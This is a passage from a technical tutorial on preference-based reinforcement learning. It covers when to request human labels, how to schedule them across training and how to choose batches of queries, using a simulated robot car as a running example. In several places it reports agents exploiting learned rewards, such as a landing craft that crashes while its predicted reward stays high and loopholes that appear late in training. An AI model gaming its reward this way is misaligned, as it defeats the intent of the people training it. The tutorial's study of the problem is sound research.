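where $\pi^\star$ is the best policy and $\|v\|_M$ means $\sqrt{v^\top M v}$. The term with the weights is the error left after fitting the labels. The other term is large if the labelled pairs say little about how $\pi^\star$ and $\hat\pi$ differ. Nobody knows either policy when the queries go out, so REGIME makes this term small for every possible pair of policies.

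The engineer can also tune the reward model and the learning algorithm afterwards without keeping the labelers waiting, and can reuse the same trajectories to learn other rewards built from the same features. If one customer wants the car to drive fast and another wants it to drive gently, each has to supply labels, but the car doesn't have to explore again.

### How many trajectories and how many labels

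Zhan and colleagues give separate bounds for trajectory pairs and labels. For an environment with $|S|$ states, $|A|$ actions and $d$ reward features, and an allowed suboptimality of $\varepsilon$, the bounds are

$$N_{\text{traj}} = \tilde O\!\left(\frac{|S|^2|A|\,d + \kappa^2 d^2}{\varepsilon^2}\right), \qquad N_{\text{labels}} = \tilde O\!\left(\frac{\kappa^2 d^2}{\varepsilon^2}\right).$$

These bounds leave out constants, logarithms, and factors for trajectory length and feature size. The number of states affects only the bound on trajectories. Zhan and colleagues compare REGIME with a 2021 algorithm by Pacchiano and colleagues, which requests a label for every pair of trajectories it collects. That algorithm's bounds on trajectories and labels both equal REGIME's bound on trajectories.

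The factor $\kappa$ is the largest value of $1/(p(1-p))$, where $p$ is the probability that the person prefers the first trajectory. It is large when some comparisons are so lopsided that the answer gives almost no information. If every trajectory's reward is at most $r_{\max}$, then $\kappa = 2 + e^{r_{\max}} + e^{-r_{\max}}$.

With 100 states, 4 actions, 6 features and $r_{\max} = 1$, $\kappa$ is about 5.1, so the term for labels is about 930 and the term for learning the environment is 240,000. The older algorithm's label bound is then about 260 times as high as REGIME's. Raising $r_{\max}$ to 5 raises $\kappa$ to about 150 and the term for labels to about 815,000, so the older bound is only 1.3 times as high. These figures compare worst-case bounds and do not predict real budgets, but they suggest that the savings could be small when some trajectories are much better than others.

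A car's position is continuous, so $|S|$ is infinite. For environments whose transitions are also linear in known features, Zhan and colleagues replace $|S|^2|A|d$ with $d^5$ times a term for the size of the set of policies, and the bound on labels stays the same. They also analyse queries that compare two actions in the same state instead of two trajectories. This replaces $r_{\max}$ with the most that a single action can change the outcome, which is often much smaller, but it assumes that people can judge how each action would turn out if every later action were optimal.

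The weak point is the search for pairs of policies, a kind of search that *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* explains is intractable in general, even with a small table of states and a perfectly known environment. Ordinary planning can find the best policy efficiently because it adds up rewards step by step. The score in REGIME is instead a norm, which is convex, and maximising a convex function over all possible behaviours is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast in every case. The maximum lies at policies that always take the same action in a given state, but with 4 actions and 100 states there are $4^{100}$, about $10^{60}$, such policies.

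The same paper avoids the search by drawing reward weights at random from a bell curve that is widest where past comparisons reveal least, then training a policy on that reward with ordinary reinforcement learning. In the exploration-only version, the answers do not affect which policies the agent tries, so people could in principle answer every query at the end. On a cart-pole balancing task, this version produced a final policy competitive with one trained on the true reward, using at most 150 labels. The agent performed badly during training, so this approach is better suited to simulation than to real settings such as public roads.

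### Why the two results do not conflict

Christiano and colleagues found that asking early fails, while Zhan and colleagues proved that asking before policy training can succeed. The difference is coverage, which Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, express as a ratio:

$$C = \max_{h,\,s,\,a} \frac{\text{probability that the best policy is in state } s \text{ and takes action } a \text{ at step } h}{\text{probability of the same event in the collected data}}.$$

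Suppose the best driving policy brakes near the goal at step 50 in 20% of its runs, and a car driving at random does so in 1%. Then $C$ is at least 20. If exploration raises the 1% to 10%, the ratio for that event falls to 2. If the collected data never include the event, $C$ is infinite.

Ren and Xie prove that when all preferences come from data collected in advance, the final policy's suboptimality is at most of order $H^2\sqrt{C/n}$, ignoring logarithms and factors that depend on the preference model. Here $H$ is the number of steps in a trajectory and $n$ is the number of labels. The same guarantee therefore takes ten times as many labels with $C = 20$ as with $C = 2$, and if $C$ is infinite, no number of labels gives any guarantee.

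In Pong, winning shots are common in good play and almost absent from a beginner's clips, so $C$ is enormous. REGIME is designed to rule out such gaps before the first query. It needs to cover only differences between features, which is easier than covering every state and action, because a linear reward with the right weights is also correct in new situations. Christiano and colleagues' neural network had no such guarantee. Ren and Xie's algorithm also deliberately gives low estimates to behaviour that the data barely support, whereas the Pong agent was trained to maximise predicted reward.

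An engineer can't calculate $C$ for a real task because $C$ depends on the best policy, which training is supposed to find. It would therefore be risky to assume that the car has explored enough and use all 600 labels after exploration.

### Exploring briefly, then asking throughout

*PEBBLE* (2021) combines a short period of exploration with queries throughout training. For the first 10,000 steps, or about ten runs on the walking tasks, the agent receives a reward for novelty. The reward is the distance from its current state to the $k$-th nearest state in its stored experience, rescaled to stay in a steady range. With $k = 5$, the car would earn more at a spot 20 metres from the fifth-nearest stored position than at a spot one metre from it. The teacher then answers queries in sessions 20,000 steps apart on the walking tasks.

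PEBBLE also saves steps by learning from stored experience many times, so it rescores that experience whenever it refits the reward model. Otherwise, a car once rewarded for speeding past pedestrians would keep learning from the old scores after the reward model had begun to penalise speeding. Christiano and colleagues dealt with changing rewards by using algorithms that learn from fresh experience, which generally need many more steps.

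PEBBLE tested these two ideas separately by training a four-legged robot to walk with 1,400 labels from a scripted teacher, repeating each experiment ten times. Recalculating the stored rewards improved performance considerably. Adding the exploration phase sped up learning and raised final performance further. The complete algorithm matched an agent trained on the true reward. Exploration also helped a reimplementation of Christiano and colleagues' method on two of three walking and running tasks, so its benefit does not depend on the rest of PEBBLE.

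Exploration may help human labellers more than these tests show. A scripted teacher can rank any two clips, but a person may find two clips of random twitching impossible to compare. With people answering, PEBBLE taught a hopping robot to do backflips from 50 labels, compared with the 900 that another team used in 2017. Exploration can't account for the whole difference, because the two teams used different learning algorithms and each judged its own clips.

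Novel behaviour is not always relevant to the task, though. A car trained to reach new positions might visit every corner of a car park without once driving smoothly to the goal. PEBBLE can tolerate this because its later queries include behaviour the policy has learned since. An engineer who explored in the same way and then asked everything at once would have no later queries to correct for it.

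### Choosing queries from a fixed dataset

If the trajectories already exist, as when a company has years of driving logs, the engineer can ask all the queries before training the policy, and the agent needs no new experience. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* notes that this moves the exploration problem to whoever recorded the data. The engineer can still choose each query based on the previous answers.

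Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, do this with only ten queries per task. After each answer, their algorithm refits several reward models and estimates from each one how valuable the stored trajectories are. It then picks the two trajectories on which two of these estimates, $V_i$ and $V_j$, differ most about the gap in value:

$$\big|\,(V_i(\tau_1)-V_j(\tau_1)) - (V_i(\tau_2)-V_j(\tau_2))\,\big|.$$

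If one estimate gives the two trajectories 8 and 3 and the other gives them 4 and 6, the estimates differ by 4 on the first trajectory and by −3 on the second. The score is $|4-(-3)| = 7$, and the answer will show which estimate is closer to the truth. If the first estimate gives 8 and 7 and the second gives 4 and 3, the score is zero. The levels differ, but both estimates rate the first trajectory higher by 1, so the answer would not help to choose between them.

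With ten queries, OPRIDE's reported average was 65.3 across ten robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, compared with 57.0 for the next best method, on a scale where 100 is roughly expert performance. However, the ten task scores in the paper average 67.3. On six tasks in which a simulated ant walks through a maze, OPRIDE averaged 56.8 against 52.8. Yang and colleagues also compared ways of choosing queries on seven robot-arm tasks while keeping the rest of the algorithm fixed. The average score was 58 with random queries, 57 with queries chosen for disagreement between reward models, and 83 with OPRIDE's queries. About two thirds of OPRIDE's gain over random queries came from two tasks, inserting a peg and sweeping.

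Ten labels can produce these results partly because of what the dataset already contains. About 5% of the data came from slightly altered versions of a script written for the task. Yang and colleagues set every reward to zero and trained on the same data. On the pushing task, the resulting policy scored 57.5, nearly the same as OPRIDE's 59.1, so the labels contributed very little. On the sweeping task, it scored 29.0 against OPRIDE's 78.5, which is much better evidence that the labels mattered.

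Their error bound has one term that shrinks as the dataset grows and another that shrinks with more queries. If the dataset covers good behaviour poorly, the first term stays large however many queries people answer. For the robot car, ten labels might be plenty if the logs come from competent drivers, but 600 could be too few if they record aimless wandering.

### Testing the reward model on the newest policy

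Whichever plan the engineer chooses, they can test whether the labels have fallen behind the policy. The engineer cuts segments from the newest trajectories, pairs them at random, and records which segment in each pair the reward model expects the person to prefer. The person then labels the pairs, and the engineer counts the correct predictions before refitting the model. When labels arrive throughout training, the test requires no extra labels, because the program can use the same ones to refit the model.

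Labels held back from earlier rounds cannot replace new labels for testing a reward model, because they come from the same pool of clips as the labels used to fit it. Christiano and colleagues adjusted their fitting to keep the loss on held-back labels between 1.1 and 1.5 times the loss on fitted ones, which limits memorisation. But a reward model fitted to a beginner's games of Pong could predict preferences between other clips of that beginner well and still be useless for judging winning shots.

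Earlier labels provide a standard for comparison. Suppose the car's reward model correctly predicts 80% of held-out labels from earlier rounds. If it is equally accurate on 30 new labels, it should get about 24 right, and the chance of it getting 19 or fewer right is only about one in 40. Over 20 rounds, though, there is a 40% chance of at least one score that low even if accuracy hasn't dropped, so it makes sense to wait for a second low score before changing the plan.

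Accuracy can also fall because the car has improved. Two clips of good driving are harder to tell apart than a good one and a bad one, so even a perfect reward model would predict fewer answers correctly. The engineer should therefore look separately at pairs where the model was confident. If it gave a 90% probability to each of ten answers and only six were correct, the difficulty of comparing similar clips can't explain the misses, and the policy is probably producing behavior the labels don't cover.

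An engineer who wants to ask everything in advance can still run the test by saving 60 of the 600 labels until the policy has trained. If the reward model fails, the engineer refits it with those 60 labels and resumes training, with more queries on new behaviour if the budget allows.

The test can miss behaviour that the policy never shows. If every new clip from the Pong agent contains the same endless rally, the person will call the pairs ties and the reward model will predict the ties correctly. Some pairs should therefore compare a new clip with an older one, especially one in which the agent won a point by luck.

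## Dividing the labels across rounds

If people answer queries throughout training, an engineer still has to decide how to divide the labels between rounds. For the robot car, 600 labels over 20 rounds could mean 30 in every round, more in the early rounds, or more in the late ones. Early labels improve the reward used for the rest of training, while late labels can cover behaviour that did not exist earlier.

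### Falling, constant and rising schedules

Let $t$ be the time since training began and $T$ a constant that the engineer chooses. The three usual schedules request labels at rates proportional to

$$\text{falling: } \frac{T}{t+T}, \qquad \text{constant: } 1, \qquad \text{rising: } \frac{T+t}{T}.$$

The engineer then scales the rate so that the labels add up to the budget. By time $T$ the falling rate has halved and the rising rate has doubled. By time $2T$ the falling rate is a third of its starting value and the rising rate has tripled.

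Christiano and colleagues first collected a batch of labels on an untrained policy's behavior, then used the falling schedule. They set $T$ to 2 million frames for the robot tasks and 5 million for Atari, where the rate dropped once every 5 million frames. They wanted a good reward model from the start but also needed some labels later, when the agent reached new situations.

Ibarz and colleagues kept this shape. Their full schedule has 500 labels at the beginning and 6,300 more over 50 million agent steps. They set $T$ to 5 million steps, so the rate falls to an eleventh of its initial value. The program requests about 52 labels in the first 100,000 steps and about 5 in the last 100,000. Three quarters of the 6,300 labels fall in the first half of the run. Their human annotators labelled roughly every six hours, or about 40 sessions over ten days. The sessions would shrink from about 570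 labels to fewer than 60, or from 45 minutes to under five minutes at 750 labels an hour. The smaller budgets they tried had the same shape, so we cannot tell from their results whether another shape would have worked better.

People rarely follow such a curve exactly. Christiano and colleagues' contractors signed up for slots in a spreadsheet and worked at uneven speeds, so the real rate only roughly matched the formula. An engineer could instead keep every session the same size and lengthen the gaps between them. For the car, with $T$ equal to ten rounds, the gap between 30-label sessions would grow from about 6 trajectories to about 16.

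PEBBLE uses a constant schedule. In Lee and colleagues' settings, the walking tasks always have ten rounds of 50, 100 or 200 labels each, depending on the budget, and the robot-arm tasks have 200 rounds of 50 or 100. A constant schedule is the easiest to staff and has no $T$ to tune. PEBBLE also has less reason to use a large first round, because after its exploration phase a modest one can cover varied behaviour.

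With $T$ equal to ten rounds, the falling schedule assigns the car 53 labels in the first round and 18 in the last, and the rising schedule assigns it 15 and 45. The first ten trajectories form only 45 pairs, fewer than the 53 different pairs the falling schedule needs in the first round. Cutting each trajectory into four segments solves this, since 40 segments form 780 pairs.

### The bias towards early pairs

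A constant schedule leads to far more comparisons of old trajectories than new ones if the program draws pairs at random from all stored trajectories. Bewley and Lecue derive the size of this bias.

Suppose the program requests three labels after each of the car's 200 trajectories. When the store holds $n$ trajectories, it contains $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so each label goes to any particular pair with probability $2/(n(n-1))$. A pair becomes available when the later of its two trajectories arrives. If that is trajectory number $m$, the expected number of labels for the pair by the end of the run is

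$$3\sum_{n=m}^{200}\frac{2}{n(n-1)} \;=\; 6\sum_{n=m}^{200}\left(\frac{1}{n-1}-\frac{1}{n}\right) \;=\; 6\left(\frac{1}{m-1}-\frac{1}{200}\right).$$

All the terms in the middle sum cancel except the first and the last. A pair complete at trajectory 11 gets $6(0.1-0.005)=0.57$ labels, 19 times as many as a pair complete at trajectory 101, which gets $6(0.01-0.005)=0.03$. The earlier pair has been available for longer, and for much of that time there were few other pairs to choose from.

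About three quarters of the labels go to pairs in which both trajectories come from the first half of the run, although these are only a quarter of all pairs. The imbalance is similar when labels arrive in rounds. With 30 labels after every ten trajectories, each of the first ten trajectories appears in about 22 comparisons by the end, while each of the last ten appears in 0.3 on average. The reward model therefore learns mostly about the car's aimless early driving and almost nothing about how it drives when the engineer is about to deploy it.

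Bewley and Lecue correct this in two steps. First, every pair in a round must include at least one of the newest trajectories, which makes each pair eligible in exactly one round. If $f$ trajectories arrive between rounds, the number of newly eligible pairs in round $b$ is

$$\frac{f^2(2b-1)-f}{2}.$$

For the car, $f=10$, and the count rises from 45 in the first round to 145 in the second and 1,945 in the last, because every new trajectory can be half of a pair with any older one. The second step is to make each round's size proportional to this count. With a total budget of $k_{\max}$ labels and $n_{\max}$ trajectories, round $b$ receives

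$$k_b = \text{round}\!\left(k_{\max}\,\frac{f^2(2b-1)-f}{n_{\max}(n_{\max}-1)}\right)$$

labels. For the car this is $600(200b-110)/39{,}800$, rounded, which gives 1 label in the first round, 28 in the tenth and 59 in the last. Every pair can now expect about 0.03 labels, and every trajectory appears in about six comparisons.

The table compares this rule with the simpler schedules.

| Schedule | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 10 | Round 15 | Round 20 | First ten rounds |
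|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling, $T$ = 10 rounds | 53 | 38 | 28 | 22 | 18 | 380 |
| Constant | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 300 |
| Rising, $T$ = 10 rounds | 15 | 22 | 29 | 37 | 45 | 223 |
| Bewley and Lecue | 1 | 13 | 28 | 44 | 59 | 145 |

Their rule rises much more steeply than the simple formula, so the car's reward model gets few labels early on. After 50 trajectories, a quarter of the run, it has learned from 35 labels, compared with 150 under the constant schedule and 224 under the falling one. If the reward has six features, the typical error at that point is about 0.41, 0.20 and 0.16 respectively, by the square-root rule. All three schedules reach 0.1 by the end, but by then the policy has trained for a long time on whatever the early models rewarded.

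It is also unclear why every pair should get the same attention. Two clips of aimless driving may improve the reward model less than two clips of a car approaching the goal. Bewley and Lecue use equal attention only as a neutral starting point and then favour trajectories whose estimated scores are high or uncertain.

An engineer who wants to avoid the slow start can adopt the first step without the second. If the car still gets 30 labels every round but every pair includes a new trajectory, each of the last ten trajectories appears in about 3 comparisons instead of 0.3. This gives the newest behaviour a reasonable number of labels, but some bias remains because each of the first ten trajectories still appears in about 15 comparisons.

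### Bewley and Lecue's experiments

Bewley and Lecue tested the rising rule with a simulated teacher and five runs on each of four tasks: balancing a pendulum, landing a small spacecraft, finding food in a maze while avoiding lava, and driving the robot car. The program collected labels for the first 100 trajectories, or 200 for the car, then fixed the reward model and let the agent continue training. The agents did about as well as agents trained on a reward learned from a ready-made set of trajectories, scoring slightly higher on the pendulum and maze tasks and slightly lower on the other two.

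In one of the maze runs, the late labels were clearly useful. The reward model was a tree of simple rules, each giving a reward to one region of the maze. The true food region began at 8 on both axes. Between the eighth and tenth rounds, the program split one of the tree's regions, merged it again and split it at a different place. The resulting region of highest reward began at 7.95 on one axis and 8.06 on the other. By the formula, those last three rounds contained about 307 of the 600 labels.

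The results with human answers were less encouraging at first. One of the two researchers answered the queries on the maze and landing tasks, again over the first 100 trajectories. Both agents soon earned high predicted rewards, but their true performance gradually fell after the reward model was final. In the maze, the high-reward region extended beyond the food, so the agent sometimes stopped just short of it. The landing agent earned a high reward for being near the ground at any speed, so it crashed.

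He then spread the same label budget over 300 trajectories in the maze and 190 in the landing task. True performance no longer fell, and it nearly matched that of an agent trained on the true reward. The new landing reward penalised descending too fast, and the craft slowed as it approached the ground.

These runs support asking later into training, but they are weak evidence on whether rounds should grow. Both attempts used the rising rule, and Bewley and Lecue did not run a constant schedule for comparison. In the maze, the longer period made the last round smaller, about 39 labels instead of 115, yet the result was better. Each setting was also run only once, and the same person answered the queries in both attempts, the second time after seeing how the first had failed.

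The problem had not appeared in runs with the simulated teacher, even though those runs also stopped collecting labels after 100 trajectories on these two tasks. A pilot with an accurate simulated teacher may therefore be unreliable for deciding when to collect the last human labels.

### A direct comparison of the three shapes

Lee and colleagues compared constant, falling and rising schedules with the same total number of labels, using PEBBLE with a perfect simulated teacher and ten runs per schedule. The falling schedule doubled the size of the first round and the rising schedule halved it. Neither brought a large gain in most environments, and they describe both as less effective than the constant schedule.

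This is useful evidence against spending much effort on tuning the shape, but the shapes tested were fairly mild. With 1,000 labels in ten rounds, the constant schedule has 100 labels per round. A falling schedule that starts at 200 and follows the formula ends at about 54, and a rising one that starts at 50 ends at 150. Bewley and Lecue's rule makes the last round for the car about 40 times as large as the first.

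The description of the falling schedule is also hard to take literally. Lee and colleagues define $T$ as the length of an episode, meaning one run of the task, which is 1,000 steps on the walking tasks. With rounds at least 20,000 steps apart, the second round would be less than a twentieth the size of the first, and the first would contain almost 90% of the labels. But the first round was only twice the size used in the constant schedule, so the schedule they ran presumably fell much more slowly. Anyone copying the formula should choose $T$ as a substantial fraction of the training run, as the Atari teams did.

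PEBBLE may have made the shape of the label schedule matter less. Its exploration phase makes early labels more informative, and it rescores past steps with the updated reward model, so steps taken under a poor early reward remain useful. An agent that learns only from fresh experience would lose more from a slow start.

Using a perfect teacher probably also understates the value of late labels. Late in training, the clips tend to be similar in quality, and people find similar clips hard to rank. Suppose a teacher follows the Bradley–Terry model and two clips differ by 2 in total reward. The teacher picks the better one 88% of the time, so about 7 independent answers put the result two standard errors from chance. If the clips differ by only 0.2, the teacher picks the better one 55% of the time, and the same confidence takes about 400 answers. A perfect teacher ranks either pair correctly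 with one answer. With human teachers, a larger share of the labels may therefore need to come at the end than this experiment suggests.

At the other extreme, Christiano and colleagues' agents did badly when all the labels were collected at the beginning. Together, the two experiments suggest that collecting moderately more labels early does little harm, but that labelling should not stop early. Neither experiment tested the wide range of schedules in between.

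Lee and colleagues suggest that a schedule that adapts during training might do better than any fixed formula. They mention meta-gradients, which adjust a setting by estimating how a small change in it would affect later performance. They did not test this, and it would be harder with human teachers because there would be no true reward to measure performance against.

### When to ask early and when to ask late

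Early labels matter most when the policy could settle into a bad habit before anyone corrects it. This happened quickly when Bewley and Lecue trained the robot car on a reward learned from a survey of 62 people. The reward model wrongly penalised the car for leaving a central corridor and, within the corridor, rewarded it for facing away from a distant goal. By episode 50 of 1,000, the agent had learned to avoid two of the regions with negative reward, and it then explored less and mostly settled for moderate rewards elsewhere. Nobody corrected the reward during that run, so it doesn't show whether later labels would have undone the habit. But Bewley and Lecue's schedule would have provided only 35 labels by the fiftieth trajectory, which is little evidence for avoiding such mistakes.

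Collecting more of the labels in early rounds also makes sense when regret matters, because labels that arrive in the last round cannot prevent earlier bad runs. It makes sense too when environment steps are expensive, because every step under a misleading reward costs money and may teach the policy little.

The engineer may also not know how long training will take. The falling schedule needs the fewest extra labels if training runs long. If the car needs 400 trajectories instead of 200, continuing along the falling curve for another 20 rounds takes about 270 extra labels, while the constant schedule takes 600. Bewley and Lecue's rule takes about 1,800 if the engineer keeps the same number of labels per pair. To avoid that, the engineer would have to know the final number of trajectories at the start.

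Good early behaviour makes early labels more useful. In Ibarz and colleagues' runs with demonstrations, the agent had already learned to imitate an expert before the first round, so annotators were not judging random play. In some runs, the program also generated labels automatically by pairing each clip from the first 500 queries with an expert clip and recording the expert's as better, which added 1,000 labels. Scores rose in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, but fell in Breakout, where the expert had never tunnelled behind the wall. An engineer with good demonstrations could use this method to start training and save more of the human labels for later.

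When the agent starts from scratch, early labels often provide little information, because random behaviour is probably hard for people to judge, as *PEBBLE* notes. Christiano and colleagues warned contractors on the pendulum task to expect many ties, because both pendulums would have fallen, and many clips they couldn't assess, because the pendulum was off the screen. Ties do teach the reward model something, but a round in which nearly every answer is a tie teaches it little for the time people spend.

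Late labels are more valuable when a task has stages that a beginner never reaches. For example, if a spacecraft always crashes far from the landing pad, people cannot say how gently it should touch down. Late labels are also more valuable when only the final policy matters, or when the agent will train for a long time and so has more chances to find loopholes in the reward.

For the simulated robot car, a constant schedule is a sensible default, with at least one new trajectory in every pair. Adjusting the schedule's shape much further is probably not worthwhile without a pilot study that compares schedules under an error-prone teacher.

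### Signs that the shape is wrong

The engineer can check how stable the reward model is without using any labels. After each refit, the program predicts the answers for the same 100 stored pairs and counts how many predictions changed since the previous round. Many changes are normal at first. In Bewley and Lecue's runs, the tree of rules grew quickly in early rounds, then settled at a slightly smaller size, with fewer large changes. If 30 of the 100 predictions still change after the last round, labelling has probably stopped too soon.

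A low count is weaker evidence because a reward model can be stable and wrong. The program should therefore occasionally replace some of the 100 pairs with new clips, and people still need to label recent behaviour to check whether the predictions are right.

When early rounds are too small, the new clips often start to look alike before the agent can do the task. The car might circle in one corner because an early reward model happened to score that highly, and later rounds would then contain little else to compare. When early rounds are too large, people answer many queries with "tie" or "cannot compare". If half of the car's first 30 queries get those answers, the engineer should make the next few rounds smaller and wait for more varied driving.

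If too few labels arrive late in training, the agent's behaviour can get worse while the predicted reward rises. Ibarz and colleagues saw temporary episodes of this even while labels were still arriving, especially when some of the labels were wrong. How long an episode lasts depends partly on the schedule. Suppose a loophole appears nine tenths of the way through one of their full-length runs and takes 50 labels to correct. The falling schedule then supplies about 5 labels per 100,000 steps, so the correction takes about a million steps. A constant schedule with the same total number of labels would supply nearly 13 per 100,000 steps, so the correction would take about 400,000 steps.

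A small reserve of labels lets the engineer respond to how training goes without redesigning the schedule. Requesting 27 labels a round instead of 30 leaves 60 of the car's 600 labels unassigned. If the car is stuck in a corner by the fourth round, the engineer can immediately use some of them to compare that behaviour with more promising clips. If the early rounds go well, all 60 remain for the end of training, whereas the constant schedule would leave only 30 labels for the final round.

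## Choosing how many queries to ask at once

If the schedule sets 30 labels for a round, the program can send the queries one at a time and refit the reward model after every answer. It then chooses each query using all the earlier answers, but the person has to wait while it refits the model and looks for the next pair. If the program sends all 30 queries at once, it refits the model only once and several people can share the work, but it can't use any of the 30 answers to choose the other queries in the round.

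A person can spend much longer waiting for queries than answering them. Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, timed single and batch queries on simulated robot tasks. In a driving task, the program took about 36 seconds to prepare either one query or a batch of ten. Answering the robot car's 600 queries takes an hour. At these speeds, the person would also wait about six hours if the queries came one at a time, but only 30 to 40 minutes if they came in batches of ten.

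### What a batch gives up

Suppose the engineer wants to know how near a pedestrian has to be before people want the car to brake, and there are 1,024 possible thresholds. Each query shows the car passing at one distance, once braking and once not. If the person always answers correctly, ten queries asked one at a time are enough, because each answer rules out half of the remaining thresholds. A single batch would need 1,023 queries, one for every boundary between neighbouring thresholds.

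Two batches need only 62 queries. The first 31 divide the range into 32 parts, and the next 31 divide the correct part into 32 again. Three batches need 28 queries, so most of the benefit of using earlier answers comes from the first few refits. The numbers will differ in practice because real answers contain mistakes and real rewards have several features, but a few well-timed refits can still provide much of the benefit of hundreds.

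A batch can also waste queries on nearly identical questions. Programs often rank candidate pairs by how much information each answer is expected to provide, and similar pairs get similar scores. If the reward model is least certain about speed, the ten highest-scoring pairs may all contrast a fast car with a slow one. When the program sends one query at a time, the first answer about speed lowers the scores of the other nine pairs, so the next query covers something else.

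### How to spread a batch out

Biyik and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Their program draws 500,000 random pairs of trajectories, scores each pair by how much its answer should reduce the uncertainty about the weights, and keeps the 200 with the highest scores. It then chooses a batch of ten from those 200. There are about $2 \times 10^{16}$ possible batches, too many to check, so the researchers compared six shortcuts. The table lists the shortcuts from best to worst in the researchers' overall ranking.

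| Method | How it chooses ten queries |
|---|---|
| Determinantal point process | Looks for a batch whose queries have high scores and differ from each other |
| Successive elimination | Finds the two most similar queries, drops the one with the lower score, and repeats until ten remain |
| Simulated annealing | Searches by trial and error for the batch with the highest joint score, within a time limit |
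| Boundary medoids | Forms ten clusters from the outermost queries only and takes the central query of each |
| Medoids | Forms ten clusters from all the queries and takes the central query of each |
| Top scores | Takes the ten queries with the highest individual scores |

The best method uses a determinantal point process, a probability model that favours varied sets. Let $q_i$ be the score of query $i$, and let $x_i$ be the difference between the feature totals of its two trajectories. The program builds a table with the entries

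$$L_{ij} = q_i\, S_{ij}\, q_j, \qquad S_{ij} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x_i-x_j\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $S_{ij}$ is 1 for identical queries and close to 0 for very different ones, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. It then looks for the batch whose part of the table has the largest determinant. For a batch of two, this is

$$q_1^2\, q_2^2\,(1 - S_{12}^2).$$

Suppose three queries have scores of 1, 0.95 and 0.8. The first two are nearly the same, with a similarity of 0.95, while the first and third have a similarity of 0.1. The determinant is $0.9025 \times 0.0975 \approx 0.09$ for the first two and $0.64 \times 0.99 \approx 0.63$ for the first and third, so the program selects the first and third. Finding the best batch of ten exactly is NP-hard, so the program builds the batch one query at a time, adding the query that raises the determinant most.

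The comparison covered five simulated tasks, with 100 randomly generated reward functions for each. Every run used six batches of ten queries, except in the harder task of landing a spacecraft, which used nine. The determinantal method recovered the true weights fastest in four tasks, and successive elimination was fastest in the landing task. The simulated teacher never made a mistake, so the comparison probably exaggerates the harm from repeated questions. When people make errors, asking a similar question twice can help correct them.

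### What the comparison with single queries shows

These experiments do not isolate how many extra queries batching needs, because the one-by-one method designed each query from scratch by searching over the robot's possible actions, while the batch methods chose from a ready-made pool. On the landing task and on one where a robot tosses an object into a basket, that search often failed and the one-by-one method learned poorly. Biyik and colleagues expect the one-by-one method would outperform their batch methods for the same number of queries if it chose from the same pool, but they considered this too slow to run.

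Their evidence on speed is much stronger. After the first four minutes, the batch method had clearly learned more than both one-by-one and random querying. In that time, the one-by-one method could prepare about six queries in the driving task and only one in a swimming task, where each query took 146 seconds, while the batch method could prepare 60 to 80. These times depend on the hardware and on how the program searches, so an engineer should measure them again before relying on them.

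Ten people also answered queries in batches of ten, with each person answering 150 on the driving task and 150 on the tossing task. This study used successive elimination with an older scoring rule. About 70 answers were enough for safe, sensible driving, and about 100 for reasonable tossing. The study shows that batches of ten work with people, but not how many extra answers they require, because nobody answered the same queries one by one.

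The participants also wanted different things. In the tossing task, some preferred the near basket and others the far one. In the driving task, one person preferred a collision to leaving the road. If people who disagree like this share a batch, the reward model will fit a mixture of their preferences that may suit none of them. Dividing a batch between several people saves time only if they broadly agree on how the task should be done.

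All these experiments used a fixed batch size. Biyik and colleagues suggest starting with small batches and enlarging them later, because the model learns most from the first answers. They did not test this, but a later algorithm adjusts the batch size in a similar way.

### Waiting until there is enough to learn

The simple algorithm in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* trains policies on randomly drawn rewards and asks one query per iteration. A person would have to be constantly available and would answer many queries about uninformative pairs. The paper also introduces LRPO-OD (lazy randomized preference optimization with optimal design), which stores pairs of trajectories and asks about them only when the answers would be informative enough.

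The reward is again a weighted sum of $d$ features, and $x$ is a pair's feature difference. The algorithm keeps two matrices, $V$ and $W$. Like REGIME's $\Sigma$, $V$ starts at $\lambda$ times the identity matrix, and it gains $xx^\top$ for every answered query. $W$ equals $V$ plus $xx^\top$ for every stored pair that is still unanswered.

1. **Sample a reward.** The program draws weights from a bell curve centred on the current estimate $\hat\theta$ and widest where $V$ is small.
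2. **Train a policy** on the sampled reward, using any standard reinforcement learning method.
3. **Store a pair.** The program runs this policy once and also runs a comparison policy, which is the best one for $\hat\theta$. It stores both trajectories and updates $W$ without asking anyone.
4. **Check the determinant.** If $\det W$ is at most $(1+C)\det V$, the program returns to step 1. The engineer chooses the constant $C$.
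5. **Open a round.** Otherwise, the program selects queries from the stored pairs and people answer them in parallel. It then refits $\hat\theta$, trains a new comparison policy and empties the store.

The random draw in the first step keeps the agent trying behaviour that might turn out better than its current best. As long as the true weights lie in the region that the data support, the sampled reward has at least an 8.6% chance of being optimistic, meaning that it makes the best possible improvement over the comparison policy look at least as large as it really is. The proof relies on this chance staying above some fixed level, so that the agent cannot overlook a better policy for long.

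The fourth step works because $x$ depends only on the trajectories, so the program can calculate how much information the stored pairs hold before anyone answers a query. The plausible weights form an ellipsoid whose volume is proportional to $1/\sqrt{\det V}$, apart from a slowly changing factor. With $C = 1$, a round starts when answers to all the stored pairs would shrink that volume by about 30%. If the reduction is spread equally over ten features, the ellipsoid becomes only about 3% narrower in each direction, so the agent loses little by waiting until then.

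### What waiting costs

The worst case is that all the new information concerns one direction. Even then, the answers would have reduced the uncertainty in that direction by a factor of at most $\sqrt{1+C}$, because before a round opens every $x$ satisfies

$$\sqrt{x^\top V^{-1} x} \;\le\; \sqrt{1+C}\,\sqrt{x^\top W^{-1} x}.$$

The regret bound comes from adding up these uncertainties over all iterations, so waiting multiplies it by at most the same factor, apart from a constant that comes from the selection of queries. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

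$$\text{Regret}_T = O\!\left(\sqrt{(1+C)\,\kappa\, d^3\, T\,\ln^3(dT/\delta)}\right),$$

where $\kappa$ is again the factor that grows when some comparisons are very lopsided. The simple algorithm has the same bound without $(1+C)$. With $C = 1$, waiting therefore raises the guarantee by about 41%.

In return, the number of batches grows only logarithmically with the number of iterations. If no feature difference $x$ is longer than $\ell$, there are at most

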